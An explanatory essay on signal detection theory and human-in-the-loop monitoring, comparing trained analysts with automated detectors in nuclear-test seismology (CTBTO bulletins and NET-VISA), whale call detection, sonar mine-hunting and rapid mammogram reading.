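# Human expert judgement and automated detection in monitoring tasks, and when people stay in the loop

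## What it means for a person or a machine to detect better

Monitoring means watching a stream of data for rare, important events, such as a nuclear test among earthquakes or a destructive command among the thousands of harmless ones that an AI agent issues. Automatic systems now do much of this watching, but a person often stays involved. A common reason given is that people catch what machines miss. Testing that claim requires some vocabulary, because a watcher who catches more events does not always detect better.

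Aircraft technicians use ultrasound to look for cracks in wings. Cracks are rare, but missing one can kill a planeload of passengers, while reporting one that isn't there grounds a sound aircraft at great expense. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) describes a US Air Force study from the 1970s that tested how well technicians detected cracks. In the study, nicknamed "Have Cracks, Will Travel", 149 metal specimens were taken to 17 bases, where 121 technicians inspected them with ultrasound and 133 with eddy currents, a method that senses how a flaw disturbs electric currents in the metal. Some technicians called almost none of the sound specimens cracked, and others called almost all of them cracked. A technician who calls nearly everything cracked will find nearly every real crack, but those reports are useless because they don't distinguish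 cracked metal from sound metal.

### Discriminability and criterion

The signal is the event that the watcher is looking for, and noise is everything that the watcher could mistake for it. Reporting a signal is a hit, and letting it pass is a miss. Reporting a noise item is a false alarm, and letting it pass is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of signals that the watcher reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of noise items that the watcher reports. These two rates determine the other two, since the miss rate is one minus the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate is one minus the false-alarm rate.

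Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the early 1950s, deals with ambiguous evidence. Signals give the watcher more evidence on average than non-signals do, but the two ranges overlap. Swets and his co-authors illustrate this with an eye-pressure test for glaucoma. In their made-up numbers, normal eyes give readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading of 25 could come from either. The tester has to pick a cut-off and report everything above it. Lowering the cut-off increases both hits and false alarms, and raising it reduces both. Getting more hits *and* fewer false alarms takes better evidence, or a better interpretation of it, so that the two ranges overlap less.

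A watcher's performance therefore has two parts. Discriminability, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average signal and the average noise item, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is how far the cut-off sits from the point midway between those averages. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

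c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of zero means that the watcher cannot tell signals from noise at all. A positive c means a strict watcher, who wants a lot of evidence before reporting anything, and a negative c means a lenient one. (Some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the meaning.)

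Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, compares two people who take a memory test with equal numbers of old and new faces. The first recognises 84 per cent of the old faces and mistakes 16 per cent of the new ones for old. The second recognises 98 per cent of the old faces but mistakes 50 per cent of the new ones for old. The first person gets more answers right, 84 per cent against 74 per cent. Yet both have a d′ of about 2.0, which means that their memories are equally good and they differ only in how readily they say "yes".

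The formula for d′ assumes that the evidence follows a normal curve for both signals and noise, with the same spread in each. If that is wrong, d′ will shift when the watcher merely becomes stricter or more lenient. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that testing this assumption requires graded answers, such as confidence ratings, rather than yes-or-no answers alone.

### What rarity does to a good detector

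Suppose a detector, human or machine, has a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. Then z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.05) is −1.64, so d′ is about 2.49 and c is about 0.40. The detector discriminates well and has a somewhat strict criterion. Suppose it then examines 10,000 items, of which 50 are signals, a prevalence of 0.5 per cent.

| | Reported | Not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals | 40 | 10 | 50 |
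| Noise | 498 | 9,452 | 9,950 |

Of 538 reports, 40 (7 per cent) are right. If half of the items contained signals, 94 per cent of the reports would be right with the same d′ and c. The percentage is lower here because the 5 per cent false-alarm rate applies to far more items without signals.

Percentage correct is misleading here, because this detector gets about 95 per cent of the items right, while one that never reported anything would get 99.5 per cent.

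Swets and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to HIV screening of a company's employees, of whom about 3 in 1,000 carry the virus. By the estimates they cite, an employee who tests positive on both a screening test and a more conclusive follow-up test still has a 13 per cent chance of being infected. About six in seven people who test positive on both would therefore be wrongly told they had HIV.

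So where should the cut-off sit? Let p be the prevalence, and suppose that the evidence from some item is L times as likely to come from a signal as from noise. Staying silent risks a miss, with an expected cost proportional to L × p × (cost of a miss). Reporting risks a false alarm, with an expected cost proportional to (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). Reporting is the better bet when L is greater than

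β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived the rule in 1954. Their fuller version also includes the benefits of right answers; here, each cost is how much worse the error is than the right answer.

If signals and noise are equally common, and misses and false alarms are equally bad, β is 1. If the errors are still equally bad but prevalence is half a per cent, β is 199. A detector with a d′ of 2.49 that used this optimal threshold would catch about 9 of the 50 signals, with about 4 false alarms. Most people would find that many misses intolerable in a monitor for cracked wings, but treating a miss as worse than a false alarm lowers the threshold. The detector in the table reports whenever L exceeds about 2.7, which is optimal if one miss is as bad as roughly 73 false alarms. Any threshold implies such a ratio, whether or not the person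 who set it intended one.

Often they did not mean to. The HIV tests that Swets and colleagues examined had thresholds that the manufacturers chose for screening donated blood, and nobody changed them when clinics began to diagnose people with the same tests. The groups tested ran from about 30 infected people per 100,000 to 45,000 per 100,000. With costs held constant, that range moves the best β from about 3,000 down to nearly 1. (Human watchers tend to become stricter on their own when signals are rare, with consequences that no one chose.)

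### Why "the human caught more" proves nothing yet

A hit rate and a false-alarm rate together show how a detector performs at one criterion. As the criterion moves from very strict to very lenient, both rates rise, and plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate traces a curve from the bottom left to the top right. This is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and it bows higher for a better detector.

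The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes this in one number, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It is the probability that the detector picks the signal when shown one random signal and one random noise item side by side. For the detector in the table, the AUC is about 0.96 if the normal-curve assumptions hold. In the Air Force study, the average AUC for a base ranged from about 0.55, which is close to chance, to about 0.95, so the bases differed in skill as well as in their criteria, which varied widely.

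AUC does not depend on the normal-curve assumptions behind d′, and Wixted recommends it for applied work for that reason. It can still mislead when events are rare, because it averages over every false-alarm rate from 0 to 1. A monitor that handles millions of items may be practical only at false-alarm rates far below one per cent, and two detectors with the same AUC can perform very differently at those rates.

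A person can find more signals than a machine and still be the worse detector. Suppose a human analyst goes through the same 10,000 items as the detector in the table, with a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20. The analyst finds 45 of the 50 signals and the machine finds 40, but the analyst also raises 1,990 false alarms to the machine's 498. The machine is better at telling signals from noise, with a d′ of 2.49 against the analyst's 2.12, and it finds fewer signals because it was set to a stricter criterion. If that criterion were relaxed until the machine also raised 1,990 false alarms, it would find 47 or 48 of the signals under the equal-spread model.

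Real comparisons go wrong in the same way. Swets and colleagues discuss two HIV tests, one of which detected 95 per cent of infections with 17 false alarms per 100 uninfected samples, while the other detected 92 per cent with 5. Both had an AUC of 0.97, so they were about equally accurate but used different thresholds.

Another weakness of stories about people who caught what a machine missed is that they contain only signals. Wixted illustrates the problem with an imagined memory test made up entirely of faces the person has seen before. Someone with complete amnesia who says "yes" to every face would get full marks. A list of the machine's misses that a human spotted has the same flaw unless someone also counts the human's false alarms on the same stream and the signals that the machine caught and the human missed. Such a list can still be valuable because it shows that the evidence was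 there for someone to see.

This scoring requires a reference standard, a record of which cases were really signal and which were noise. The record is often less reliable than the scores based on it appear. To know for certain whether a metal specimen has a crack, an investigator has to destroy the specimen. In cancer studies, surgery and tissue analysis confirm the positive cases, but a case may be counted as negative because the patient went years without symptoms. Swets and colleagues warn in particular against using the detector under test to help establish the reference standard, because the detector is then credited for agreeing with itself. The warning also applies to human experts, because when their judgements form the standard, a machine that disagrees with them is marked wrong even when it is right.

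### Where the person stands

"Keeping a human in the loop" covers several arrangements, which give the person quite different chances to catch anything. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes them by the person's causal role in the decision. A human *in* the loop has to contribute before any decision is made, while a human *on* the loop can stop or change what the system does by default. The Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), gives an example of each. A doctor is in the loop when an AI system marks possible tumours on X-rays and the doctor has to confirm the diagnosis. An analyst is on the loop when a bank's system blocks suspicious payments by itself and the analyst can reverse the block.

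The difference between having a person in the loop and on the loop can be small in practice. A person is in the loop if the system waits for their approval before it acts. They are on the loop if the system allows thirty seconds for a veto and then goes ahead, so an action they fail to notice is carried out instead of being held. Someone who watches live can stop a particular action, but someone who reads the logs once a week can only change what the system does afterwards.

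Baum and Laux argue that someone whose approval is required but who clicks "approve" on everything is in the loop without overseeing anything, and that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better. Their taxonomy defines these terms, but experiments are needed to find out how often real approvers click without checking.

When there are too many items for people to check them all, the usual answer is triage, in which a machine sorts the items and sends only some to a person. Sending an item to a person is called escalation. Law-school admissions, another case in Swets and colleagues, work roughly like this. A formula combines each applicant's grades and test score. Applicants above one threshold are presumed admitted and those below another are presumed rejected, unless something in the file is unusual, and the committee reads the files in between most closely.

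Triage saves a great deal of labour, but it limits people's ability to catch what machines miss. If the machine scores a signal too low to escalate, the person never sees it, so someone who checks only the machine's alerts can clear away false alarms but cannot add any hits. The machine's confident misses stay hidden unless somebody also samples the items it passed as harmless. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy regulator, lists the belief that systems will hand over control in unusual cases among its "flawed assumptions". The briefing notes that even a system that registers high uncertainty may not hand over, particularly if it has no explicit mechanism for doing so.

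### The argument for keeping a person

The assumption behind much regulation, as Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional law, puts it, is that if an automated decision fails, a human can step in to solve or mitigate the problem. Spelled out for monitoring, the argument is that a person and a machine together will do better than the machine alone, and it rests on four premises:

1. The person can see what the machine misses.
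2. The person will be attending when it comes.
3. The person will go by their own judgement when the machine is wrong.
4. What the person adds to the machine's result will outweigh what they take away from it.

The EDPS briefing disputes assumptions similar to most of these: that operators can do the task, that automation does not affect their judgement, and that combined systems work better. Its evidence is mostly cases in which oversight failed. These cases show that none of the assumptions can be taken for granted, but they don't establish how often each one holds.

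The person also has to meet all of these conditions for the same signal. Suppose someone watches the whole stream alongside the machine that missed 10 of 50 signals. They can recognise half of those 10, are attending for 80 per cent of the ones they can recognise, and keep to their own view 70 per cent of the time when the machine reports nothing. None of these rates is very low, but the person recovers only about 3 of the 10. If they also wrongly dismiss one in ten of the machine's 40 correct reports, the pair loses 4 and ends up with 39 signals, one fewer than the machine found alone. The pairing could still be worthwhile, depending on how many of the 498 false alarms the person cleared.

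## Where trained analysts found signals that automatic systems missed

The argument for keeping people in the loop starts from the premise that they can see signals that automatic systems miss. Nuclear-test monitoring is a good place to check this, because software and trained analysts have worked through the same recordings every day for more than twenty years, and the data centre that employs the analysts keeps both sets of results.

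The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and still has not entered into force, but a preparatory organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already watches for violations with a worldwide network of sensors. According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 293 of the 321 planned stations have been certified. Most measure ground movement. Others detect sound in the sea, sound in the air too low for people to hear (infrasound), or radioactive particles and gases in the air.

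An underground explosion shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does. Someone has to detect and locate an event before anyone can ask whether it was a nuclear test. Detecting and locating events is the task on which people and software can be compared, so the signal is any real event, usually an earthquake, and the noise is anything else that sets off a sensor.

### How vibrations become a bulletin

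At each seismic station, software compares the average strength of ground movement over a short period with the average over a longer one. When the ratio passes a threshold, the software logs an "arrival", measures its time, direction and strength, and labels the type of wave. An earthquake sends out several types of wave, called phases, which travel through the Earth by different routes at different speeds. A wrong label therefore gives a wrong travel time, which misdirects the search for the source. *NET-VISA*, a 2013 paper by Arora, Russell and Sudderth on a newer detection system, reports that as many as 90 per cent of arrivals are false.

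Global Association, a program from the 1990s, groups signal arrivals at different stations if a single event could have caused them. It runs three times as more data come in, producing a Standard Event List (SEL) each time. Analysts at the CTBTO's International Data Centre start from the third list and produce two bulletins.

| List | Made by | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| SEL1 | Software, after 1 hour | Events from the primary seismic stations and the underwater sensors |
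| SEL2 | Software, after 4 hours | A new list that also uses infrasound and extra recordings requested from auxiliary seismic stations |
| SEL3 | Software, after 6 hours | The final automatic list |
| Late Event Bulletin (LEB) | Analysts | Events that analysts accept, with at least three seismic, two infrasound or two underwater stations |
| Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) | Analysts | The LEB events that also pass stricter rules, including detection by three primary stations |

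The analysts remove false events, separate events that the software has merged, and search the recordings for events it missed. According to Arora and colleagues, the older software missed nearly a third of events in the magnitude range of interest, and about half of the events it reported were spurious. Analysts also correct the wave arrivals. *Assessment of the impact of interactive analysis* (Alamneh, Qorbani Chegeni and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2023 analysts relabelled 32.8 per cent of the waves, re-timed 41.8 per cent and added 73,937 that the software had not included.

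### What the analysts added

Analysts added 167,966 events to the LEB from January 2010 to November 2022, or about 36 a day, according to Wang, Bittner and colleagues (2023) in *Analysis and Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts*. These made up 27 per cent of the LEB. The study counted LEB events whose identification numbers do not appear in SEL3. Each event in the data centre's database keeps its number through later corrections, so an event with a number missing from SEL3 must have been created by an analyst. When the researchers matched events in the two lists with a bulletin-comparison program, the share of LEB events without a counterpart in SEL3 was higher, at 36 per cent. The difference may come from automatic events that analysts kept but altered so heavily that the two versions no longer matched.

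Most of the events the analysts added were small, with magnitudes centred on about 3.5. Half had fewer than four contributing stations. Wang and colleagues also report that most were infrasound events, so the analysts did much more than pick out faint earthquakes.

*Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes*, a 2025 conference poster by Ali and Alamneh, reports that scanning found about 17 per cent of the events in the stricter REB. Again, most were below magnitude 4. Some of these events were suggestions from NET-VISA, the newer system, which analysts brought up with a button in their scanning tools and then confirmed.

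One of the added events that Wang and colleagues studied had a magnitude of 4.4 and happened just off the coast of central Chile. Eight seismic stations detected it, and the distant ones recorded it clearly. The software initially found the event and listed it in SEL1 with a magnitude of 3.8, but it was missing from SEL2 and SEL3.

Wang and colleagues point to the wave labels, which the station software got wrong at every station, or at all but one (their slides give both counts). They then checked 4,845 earlier events from the same area to see whether this was an isolated error. At the nearest station, the software had used the label Pn, for a wave that travels along the boundary beneath the Earth's crust, 69 times for every 100 times analysts did. At LPAZ, a station in Bolivia, it had used the label only 7 times for every 100. LPAZ was also one of the stations most likely to detect an event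 in that area, so the same mistake could have affected many events.

Arora and colleagues explain that Global Association cannot change a wave label once the station software has assigned it. Arrivals that belonged together could therefore look inconsistent, which is probably why the software lost the event when it rebuilt its list. An analyst can try a different label and see that the arrivals then fit together. The problem was worse in this region because it has no seismic arrays (groups of linked sensors that pick up weak signals better than single ones), and the nearby stations recorded only weak, gradual onsets.

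This software missed real events that trained people could recognise. But in the Chilean case, the cause was a design rule that prevented the program from revising an early mistake, and programmers can change that rule.

### A program that can change its mind about a label

NET-VISA, which Arora and colleagues began in 2009, drops that rule. It searches for the set of events that best explains everything the stations recorded, and everything they failed to record. If y is the set of arrivals and x is a possible set of events, it looks for the x that makes this product largest:

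P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x) is the probability of those events before anyone looks at the arrivals. The 2013 version of the model uses an average rate of about 4.6 events an hour worldwide, with ten times as many above magnitude 3 as above magnitude 4. It gives most of the location probability to places that have had earthquakes before, but spreads 0.1% evenly over the globe to allow for explosions in places with no history of earthquakes.

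P(y | x) is the probability of getting those arrivals if those events happened. The program calculates it from each station's chance of detecting each of 14 wave types, given the event's size, depth and distance, and from the usual measurement errors. It treats the wave label as one more measurement that could be wrong.

To decide whether a single event should stay on the list, the program gives it a score:

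score = P(event) × F₁ × F₂ × F₃ …

Each type of wave at each station has one factor, F. Let d be the chance that the station would detect that wave. If the station recorded nothing, F is 1 − d. If it recorded an arrival, F is d times the probability of such an arrival from this event, divided by the probability of one from noise or the tail of an earlier wave. The program deletes any event that scores below 1. This is essentially the optimal reporting rule from signal detection theory when misses and false alarms are equally bad. P(event) stands in for prevalence, and the product of the F factors is the likelihood ratio, L.

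The score takes account of stations that recorded nothing, which older methods typically ignored. If a station that would detect a wave 95 per cent of the time recorded nothing, the score falls to a twentieth of what it would otherwise be.

Arora and colleagues describe an event north of New Zealand in March 2009. Two Australian stations recorded it. A station in New Zealand recorded its slower Sn wave, but the software missed the faster Pn wave that normally arrives first. Global Association accepts an Sn only if it also has a Pn, so it left out the New Zealand arrival, used one from Argentina instead, and placed the event about 8 degrees (roughly 900 kilometres) from the analysts' location. The analysts had gone back to the recording and added the missing Pn by hand. NET-VISA also lacked the Pn, but it accepted the Sn alone and placed the event within 2 degrees of the analysts' location.

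On a week of data from 2009 containing 832 LEB events, the older software found 69.7 per cent and NET-VISA found 88.5 per cent. The gap was small above magnitude 4 (86.6 against 92.1 per cent) and much larger between magnitudes 3 and 4 (66.5 against 88.0 per cent), where analysts added most of their events. The results held up in daily operation. From July 2018 to July 2019, NET-VISA's automatic list contained 86.4 per cent of the events in the REB, against 69.8 per cent for the older software working from the same arrivals. A better program could therefore find more than half of the events the older one missed.

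The data centre also checked for events that its reviewers had missed. Two analysts went back over three days of already reviewed data and examined 116 events that NET-VISA had proposed but that were not in the LEB. They accepted 42 as real, though only six of these met the rules for the REB. Reviewers had therefore missed 14 events a day, compared with the 36 a day that they add to the older software's list. The analysts rejected the other 74 proposals, so people still had to check NET-VISA's output.

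All the analysts have used NET-VISA's suggestions since January 2018. *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA* (Ali, Qorbani and colleagues, 2023) found that this increased the number of events in the LEB by about 4.6 per cent, or seven a day.

A program that expects events where earthquakes have happened before might miss a nuclear test in a quiet place, which is what the treaty's monitors most need to find. Location matters little when the signal is strong. North Korea's 2013 test scored 821.5 on a logarithmic scale, and its location accounted for only −12.7 of that. But the weak event north of New Zealand scored just 16.0 on the same kind of scale, so an improbable location could determine whether the program detects an event like that.

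### When the analysts' answers are the answer key

An 86.4 per cent overlap with the REB measures agreement with the analysts who wrote it, not accuracy. Analysts score 100 per cent by this measure whatever they do, a problem that Swets and colleagues warned about.

Using the REB as the reference distorts the count of false alarms as well as hits. In the same year of operation, 52.5 per cent of NET-VISA's events did not appear in the REB, compared with 55.9 per cent for the older software. Some of NET-VISA's unmatched events were certainly false, but others may have been real, because a real event can be absent from the REB.

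The REB's rules exclude real events that too few primary stations detected. The share of LEB events that did not reach the REB grew from 4 per cent in 2002 to 26 per cent in 2022. Analysts also miss some events. Arora and colleagues describe one in Central Asia that NET-VISA pieced together from three stations. It met the LEB's criteria, but neither SEL3 nor the LEB contained it. A regional bulletin from Kazakhstan confirmed that the event was real, yet it counted as a false alarm when NET-VISA was scored against the LEB.

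A different technique suggests that there are many more such events. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes a method that searches new recordings for signals with the same shape as a known event's. Events from nearly the same place leave similar traces, so the method can find signals too weak to pass the ordinary threshold. In earlier trials, experienced analysts at the data centre reviewed the candidates and ended up with 50 to 70 per cent more events than the REB contained, all of which met the centre's own criteria. The analysts had not found these events themselves, but they could recognise them when shown the candidates.

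Developers still score NET-VISA against the analysts. In *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA*, Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues report that overlap with the LEB rose from 0.770 to 0.780 in a version that learns from about ten years of data. That increase alone doesn't show whether the new version finds events better or only matches the analysts more closely.

NET-VISA is also trained on the LEB, but it can still do better than the LEB's analysts. This is probably because it uses the LEB to estimate general quantities, such as how often a given station detects a given wave and how large the station's timing errors tend to be. It can then apply those quantities to every arrival, including ones that no analyst examined.

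### Checking both against an independent record

To compare analysts and automatic systems fairly, researchers need a record that neither produced. National and regional networks can supply one because they have many more stations in their own areas than the global network does. Arora and colleagues used four such networks.

| Region | Events in regional record | LEB: share found | NET-VISA: share found | LEB: share of reports confirmed | NET-VISA: share of reports confirmed |
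|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental US | 132 | 3.0% | 14.4% | 100% | 90.5% |
| Kazakhstan | 65 | 16.9% | 29.2% | 73.3% | 70.4% |
| Italy | 96 | 1.0% | 2.1% | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| Japan | 1,565 | 1.9% | 2.2% | 100% | 83.3% |

Both found a low share of the earthquakes because regional networks record many tiny ones that the global network has little chance of detecting. NET-VISA found more in every region. In the United States it did so with few unconfirmed reports, but 14.4 per cent of 132 is only 19 events, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

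Staff at the data centre ran a larger test on data from 2013, using earthquakes and explosions that seismologists had located to within 5 kilometres, independently of the data centre's bulletins. Of these, 93 appeared in SEL3, the LEB and NET-VISA's list, 20 only in the LEB and NET-VISA's list, and 8 only in the LEB. The published count for events only in NET-VISA's list is also 93. The repeated number could be a mistake, but the published results still rank NET-VISA first of the three.

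This is good evidence that the analysts missed real events. It is weaker evidence that NET-VISA was the better detector, because the test did not count false alarms, and NET-VISA reported 62,487 events that year while the LEB listed 42,782.

A test that counted both kinds of error had a different result. In *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring*, Moore and Russell (2017) examined two weeks of recordings from the western United States after a magnitude 6.0 earthquake near Wells, Nevada, in 2008. Their reference standard drew on regional networks and an aftershock study that used temporary instruments. They mainly tested SIGVISA, a research system that works from the full recordings instead of a list of arrivals, so it can use signals that the station software did not log.

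| Bulletin | Share of real events found | Share of reports that were right |
|---|---|---|
| SEL3 (older software) | 6.4% | 51% |
| NET-VISA | 7.3% | 54.7% |
| LEB (analysts) | 9% | Nearly 100% |
| SIGVISA | 19.3% | 51% |
| SIGVISA, most lenient setting | 33% | 14% |

Here the analysts beat NET-VISA on both measures. SIGVISA found about twice as many events as the analysts, but half of its reports were wrong, compared with almost none of theirs. These figures do not show how many events SIGVISA would find if it were as strict as the analysts. It also needed 840 processor cores running for 48 hours to analyse the two weeks.

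NET-VISA may have done worse than the analysts at Wells but better in 2013 partly because of the test period. Its model treats events as independent of one another, which describes aftershocks poorly, although an earlier version handled the larger aftershocks of Japan's 2011 earthquake well. The tests also used different versions of NET-VISA and different reference events. Together, they suggest the analysts were very good at avoiding false alarms but much less good at finding everything the network recorded.

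CTBTO reports that its technical committee, Working Group B, approved replacing the older software's list with NET-VISA's as the starting point for the analysts' review. The report does not describe a completed switch. Analysts will still review the list and produce the final bulletin, but they should have fewer events to add by hand.

### Two observers and a judge

Most monitoring has no denser sensor network against which to check detections. Researchers can still compare a person with a program without assuming either is correct, by treating both as fallible observers of the same recording. This is called a double-observer design.

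Suppose a person marks 70 whale calls in a recording, a program marks 90, 63 of the calls are on both lists, and every mark is a real call. If the person's list is the answer key, the program is scored as missing 7 calls and raising 27 false alarms. But each list can also be used to test the other. The program found 63 of the person's 70 calls, a hit rate of 90 per cent, and the person found 63 of the program's 90, a hit rate of 70 per cent. If the two miss calls independently, the recording contains about 70 × 90 / 63 = 100 calls, including three that neither found.

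In practice, the observers' misses are rarely independent, because faint calls are hard for everyone to detect. More calls will escape both observers than the formula suggests, and its estimates of both hit rates will be too high. The lists also contain mistakes, so someone has to judge the marks the observers disagree on.

*Deep learning algorithm outperforms experienced human observer* (Miller, Madhusudhana and Aulich, 2022) used this design on the D-calls of Antarctic blue whales. These are thought to be social calls, and they vary so much between whales, seasons and years that they are hard to detect automatically. The following details come from the Australian Antarctic Division's *AI better than humans at detecting blue whale calls*. Six analysts had marked about 5,000 D-calls in 2,000 hours of recordings. The researchers trained a neural network on images of the sound, then compared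 it with a human analyst on 187 hours of recordings made in 2019 at Casey, an Antarctic station. Brian Miller, a whale acoustician, judged the cases where the two disagreed.

The network found about 90 per cent of the calls and the person just over 70 per cent. The network was better at detecting very quiet calls. It went through the test recordings in 30 seconds, compared with about 10 hours of human work.

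The judge could rule against either the person or the program, and the person lost. However, the judge never saw calls that both observers missed or mistakes that both made. Miller was also the study's lead author, which matters if a judge can tell which marks came from the program. One analyst also may not represent others, and *On the reliability of acoustic annotations and automatic detections* examines how annotations of Antarctic blue whale calls vary between analysts and between one analyst's repeated attempts. Even so, these weaknesses alone can't easily explain a gap of almost 20 percentage points.

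### From sharing the work to matching the expert in sonar

In naval mine-hunting, operators examine sonar images of the seabed for mines among rocks and debris. Researchers have tried to divide this work between people and programs. In *On human perception and automatic target recognition*, Williams, Couillard and Dugelay (2014) used images from a real mine-search exercise at sea to measure recognition performance under several divisions of labour, with different amounts of operator effort. They argued that navies could gain a good deal from such arrangements at little cost or risk.

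Tellez (2019), in *Human-in-the-loop for autonomous underwater threat recognition*, used images from mine-hunting exercises on the Belgian continental shelf. Tellez allocated the images to the operator or the computer using a map of seabed texture, which showed where objects were easy or hard to recognise. Tellez concluded that the algorithms could extend and complement the operator's work. This approach is sensible because it relies on knowing in advance where the operator and the computer are each likely to fail, and does not require the program to detect its own errors.

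However, *On the Use of Tiny Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports neural networks that matched, and in some cases outperformed, a human expert at classifying underwater targets in sonar images from a variety of environments at sea. These networks had between a thousand and a million times fewer parameters (adjustable numbers) than the networks researchers had usually used, so they could run with little computing power.

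The task was classification, which is narrower than watching a whole survey for anything suspicious. But sonar exercises have an advantage as tests. Organisers who lay dummy mines know where the targets are, so they can score both the expert and the network against those known positions rather than against expert opinion.

### Which signals each side misses

The older seismic software often made mistakes when a station missed a wave or a wave was mislabelled, because the remaining arrivals no longer fitted its rules. Analysts could correct these mistakes by going back to the recording, using skill they would find hard to write down as instructions. NET-VISA automates part of this correction.

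Programs are also weak at detecting signals with few recorded examples. According to ECO Magazine's *One Whale Song Unlocks Oceans of Data* (2026), rare or hard-to-record species lack the large labelled collections needed to train a detector, and researchers have traditionally marked each call by hand. Analysts' advantage here is also shrinking. The article describes a team that adapted a human-speech detector and trained it using a single recorded blue whale song. People still help build detectors for common species. *Application of deep learning to estimate blue and fin whale call density*, a 2026 preprint, describes one that its developers trained with repeated rounds of human review.

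People also miss quiet signals and events they don't look for. After reviewing the automatic list and its suggested additions, the data centre's analysts do not systematically search the rest of the recordings. Doing so would hardly be practical for very small events, because earthquakes become about ten times more numerous with each one-unit drop in magnitude, but a program can apply the same threshold to all of them.

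None of the analysts' 167,966 additions was a known nuclear test. The only announced tests in those years were North Korea's, and the older software detected every one. The additions matter for the treaty mainly because a state hiding a test would try to make it look small. Kitov estimates that an underground cavity about 20 metres in radius could muffle a blast of around a kiloton enough to hide it.

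In February 2026 a US official alleged that China had conducted a covert nuclear test at its Lop Nor site on 22 June 2020. *US Reveals New Seismic Evidence in Claim of Covert Chinese Nuclear Test* (Indian Defense News, 2026) reports that the official cited a magnitude 2.75 signal at a station in Kazakhstan, and that China denied the allegation. Robert Floyd, head of the CTBTO, said the station had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, far below the equivalent of 500 tonnes of TNT at which the network can confidently identify a test.

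Kitov used the shape-matching method to search three days of recordings from the surrounding area and found 30 candidate events. The REB listed one event for the same period and area, with a magnitude of 3.87, which Kitov considers too strong to be mistaken for the alleged test. Most of the candidates fell between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m., which suggests mining and other industry. Analysts could establish which candidates are real, but they have not reviewed them. The network did not record the evidence needed to determine whether the two tiny signals in Kazakhstan came from a nuclear explosion.

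## What experts know but cannot say

The seismic analysts' ability to spot a wrong wave label is an example of tacit expertise, skill that people can use but cannot fully put into words. The idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was that people can pick out a familiar face among thousands without being able to explain how.

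Tacit expertise seems to give people a lasting advantage over machines. The argument goes like this:

1. Experts detect signals by using cues that they cannot state.
2. Programmers can automate only what somebody can state.
3. So programmers cannot automate what these experts do.

The evidence for the first premise is fairly good, although experts can often state more than they think they can. The second premise was true of programs that followed hand-written rules but is false of programs that learn from examples.

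### Related kinds of knowledge

Perceptual learning is a lasting change in what someone can perceive, caused by experience. A radiologist may come to see a faint mass where a student sees only ordinary tissue. The resulting expertise is often tacit, but people can also describe some of the differences they have learned to see.

Recognition-primed decision is the psychologist Gary Klein's account of how experienced people choose what to do. Klein's team studied fire commanders in the 1980s and expected them to compare two options, but most considered only one. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, explain that the commanders recognised a familiar pattern, thought of an action that suited it, and imagined carrying it out. If they foresaw a problem, they changed the plan, and they moved on to another only if they could not fix the first. The commanders used tacit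 knowledge to come up with the first idea and deliberate thought to test it. This is mainly a theory about choosing actions, whereas someone monitoring first has to notice that there is something to act on.

Contextual knowledge means knowing facts about the situation that are missing from the data, for example, that a quarry blasts rock every weekday afternoon. Experts can usually state these facts, and a machine lacks them only because nobody has entered them.

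### A hunch after half a second

Radiologists say they often have a hunch about a mammogram before finding anything wrong with it. BWH Bulletin's *Radiologists Detect Breast Cancer in 'Blink of an Eye'* (2016) describes an experiment in which radiologists with an average of about 20 years' experience identified abnormal mammograms about 75 per cent of the time after seeing them for half a second. Evans and colleagues (2016) report a d′ of about 1 for such brief glimpses. Yet the radiologists could not say where the abnormality was.

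In an earlier experiment, the same group showed 55 radiologists 100 mammograms each, displaying each image for between a quarter of a second and two seconds. Half the images contained subtle signs of cancer. The radiologists rated how abnormal each image seemed on a scale from 0 to 100, and 15 of them also clicked on a blank outline of the breasts where they thought the problem was. Their clicks landed on the abnormality 15 per cent of the time, which was no better than chance, and they located it no more accurately when they felt surer that the image was abnormal. People without medical training could not tell normal from abnormal images at the shortest exposure.

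Psychologists call this rapid overall impression the "gist" of an image. In the 2016 study, radiologists still did better than chance when they saw only the patient's other breast, which had no visible tumour. So they must have been responding to something other than the tumour, perhaps a texture that runs through the tissue. This is strong evidence that experts use cues they cannot describe.

The hunch is much less accurate than a normal reading of a mammogram, for which radiologists have a d′ of about 2.5 to 3. With a d′ of 1, a hit rate of 75 per cent implies a false-alarm rate of about 37 per cent. If 5 women in every 1,000 had cancer, only about 1 in 100 of these hunches would be right. The researchers suggested that radiologists might look harder at images that feel abnormal, and that a computer might learn to detect the same overall signal and flag the case. They did not propose diagnosing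 anyone from the hunch.

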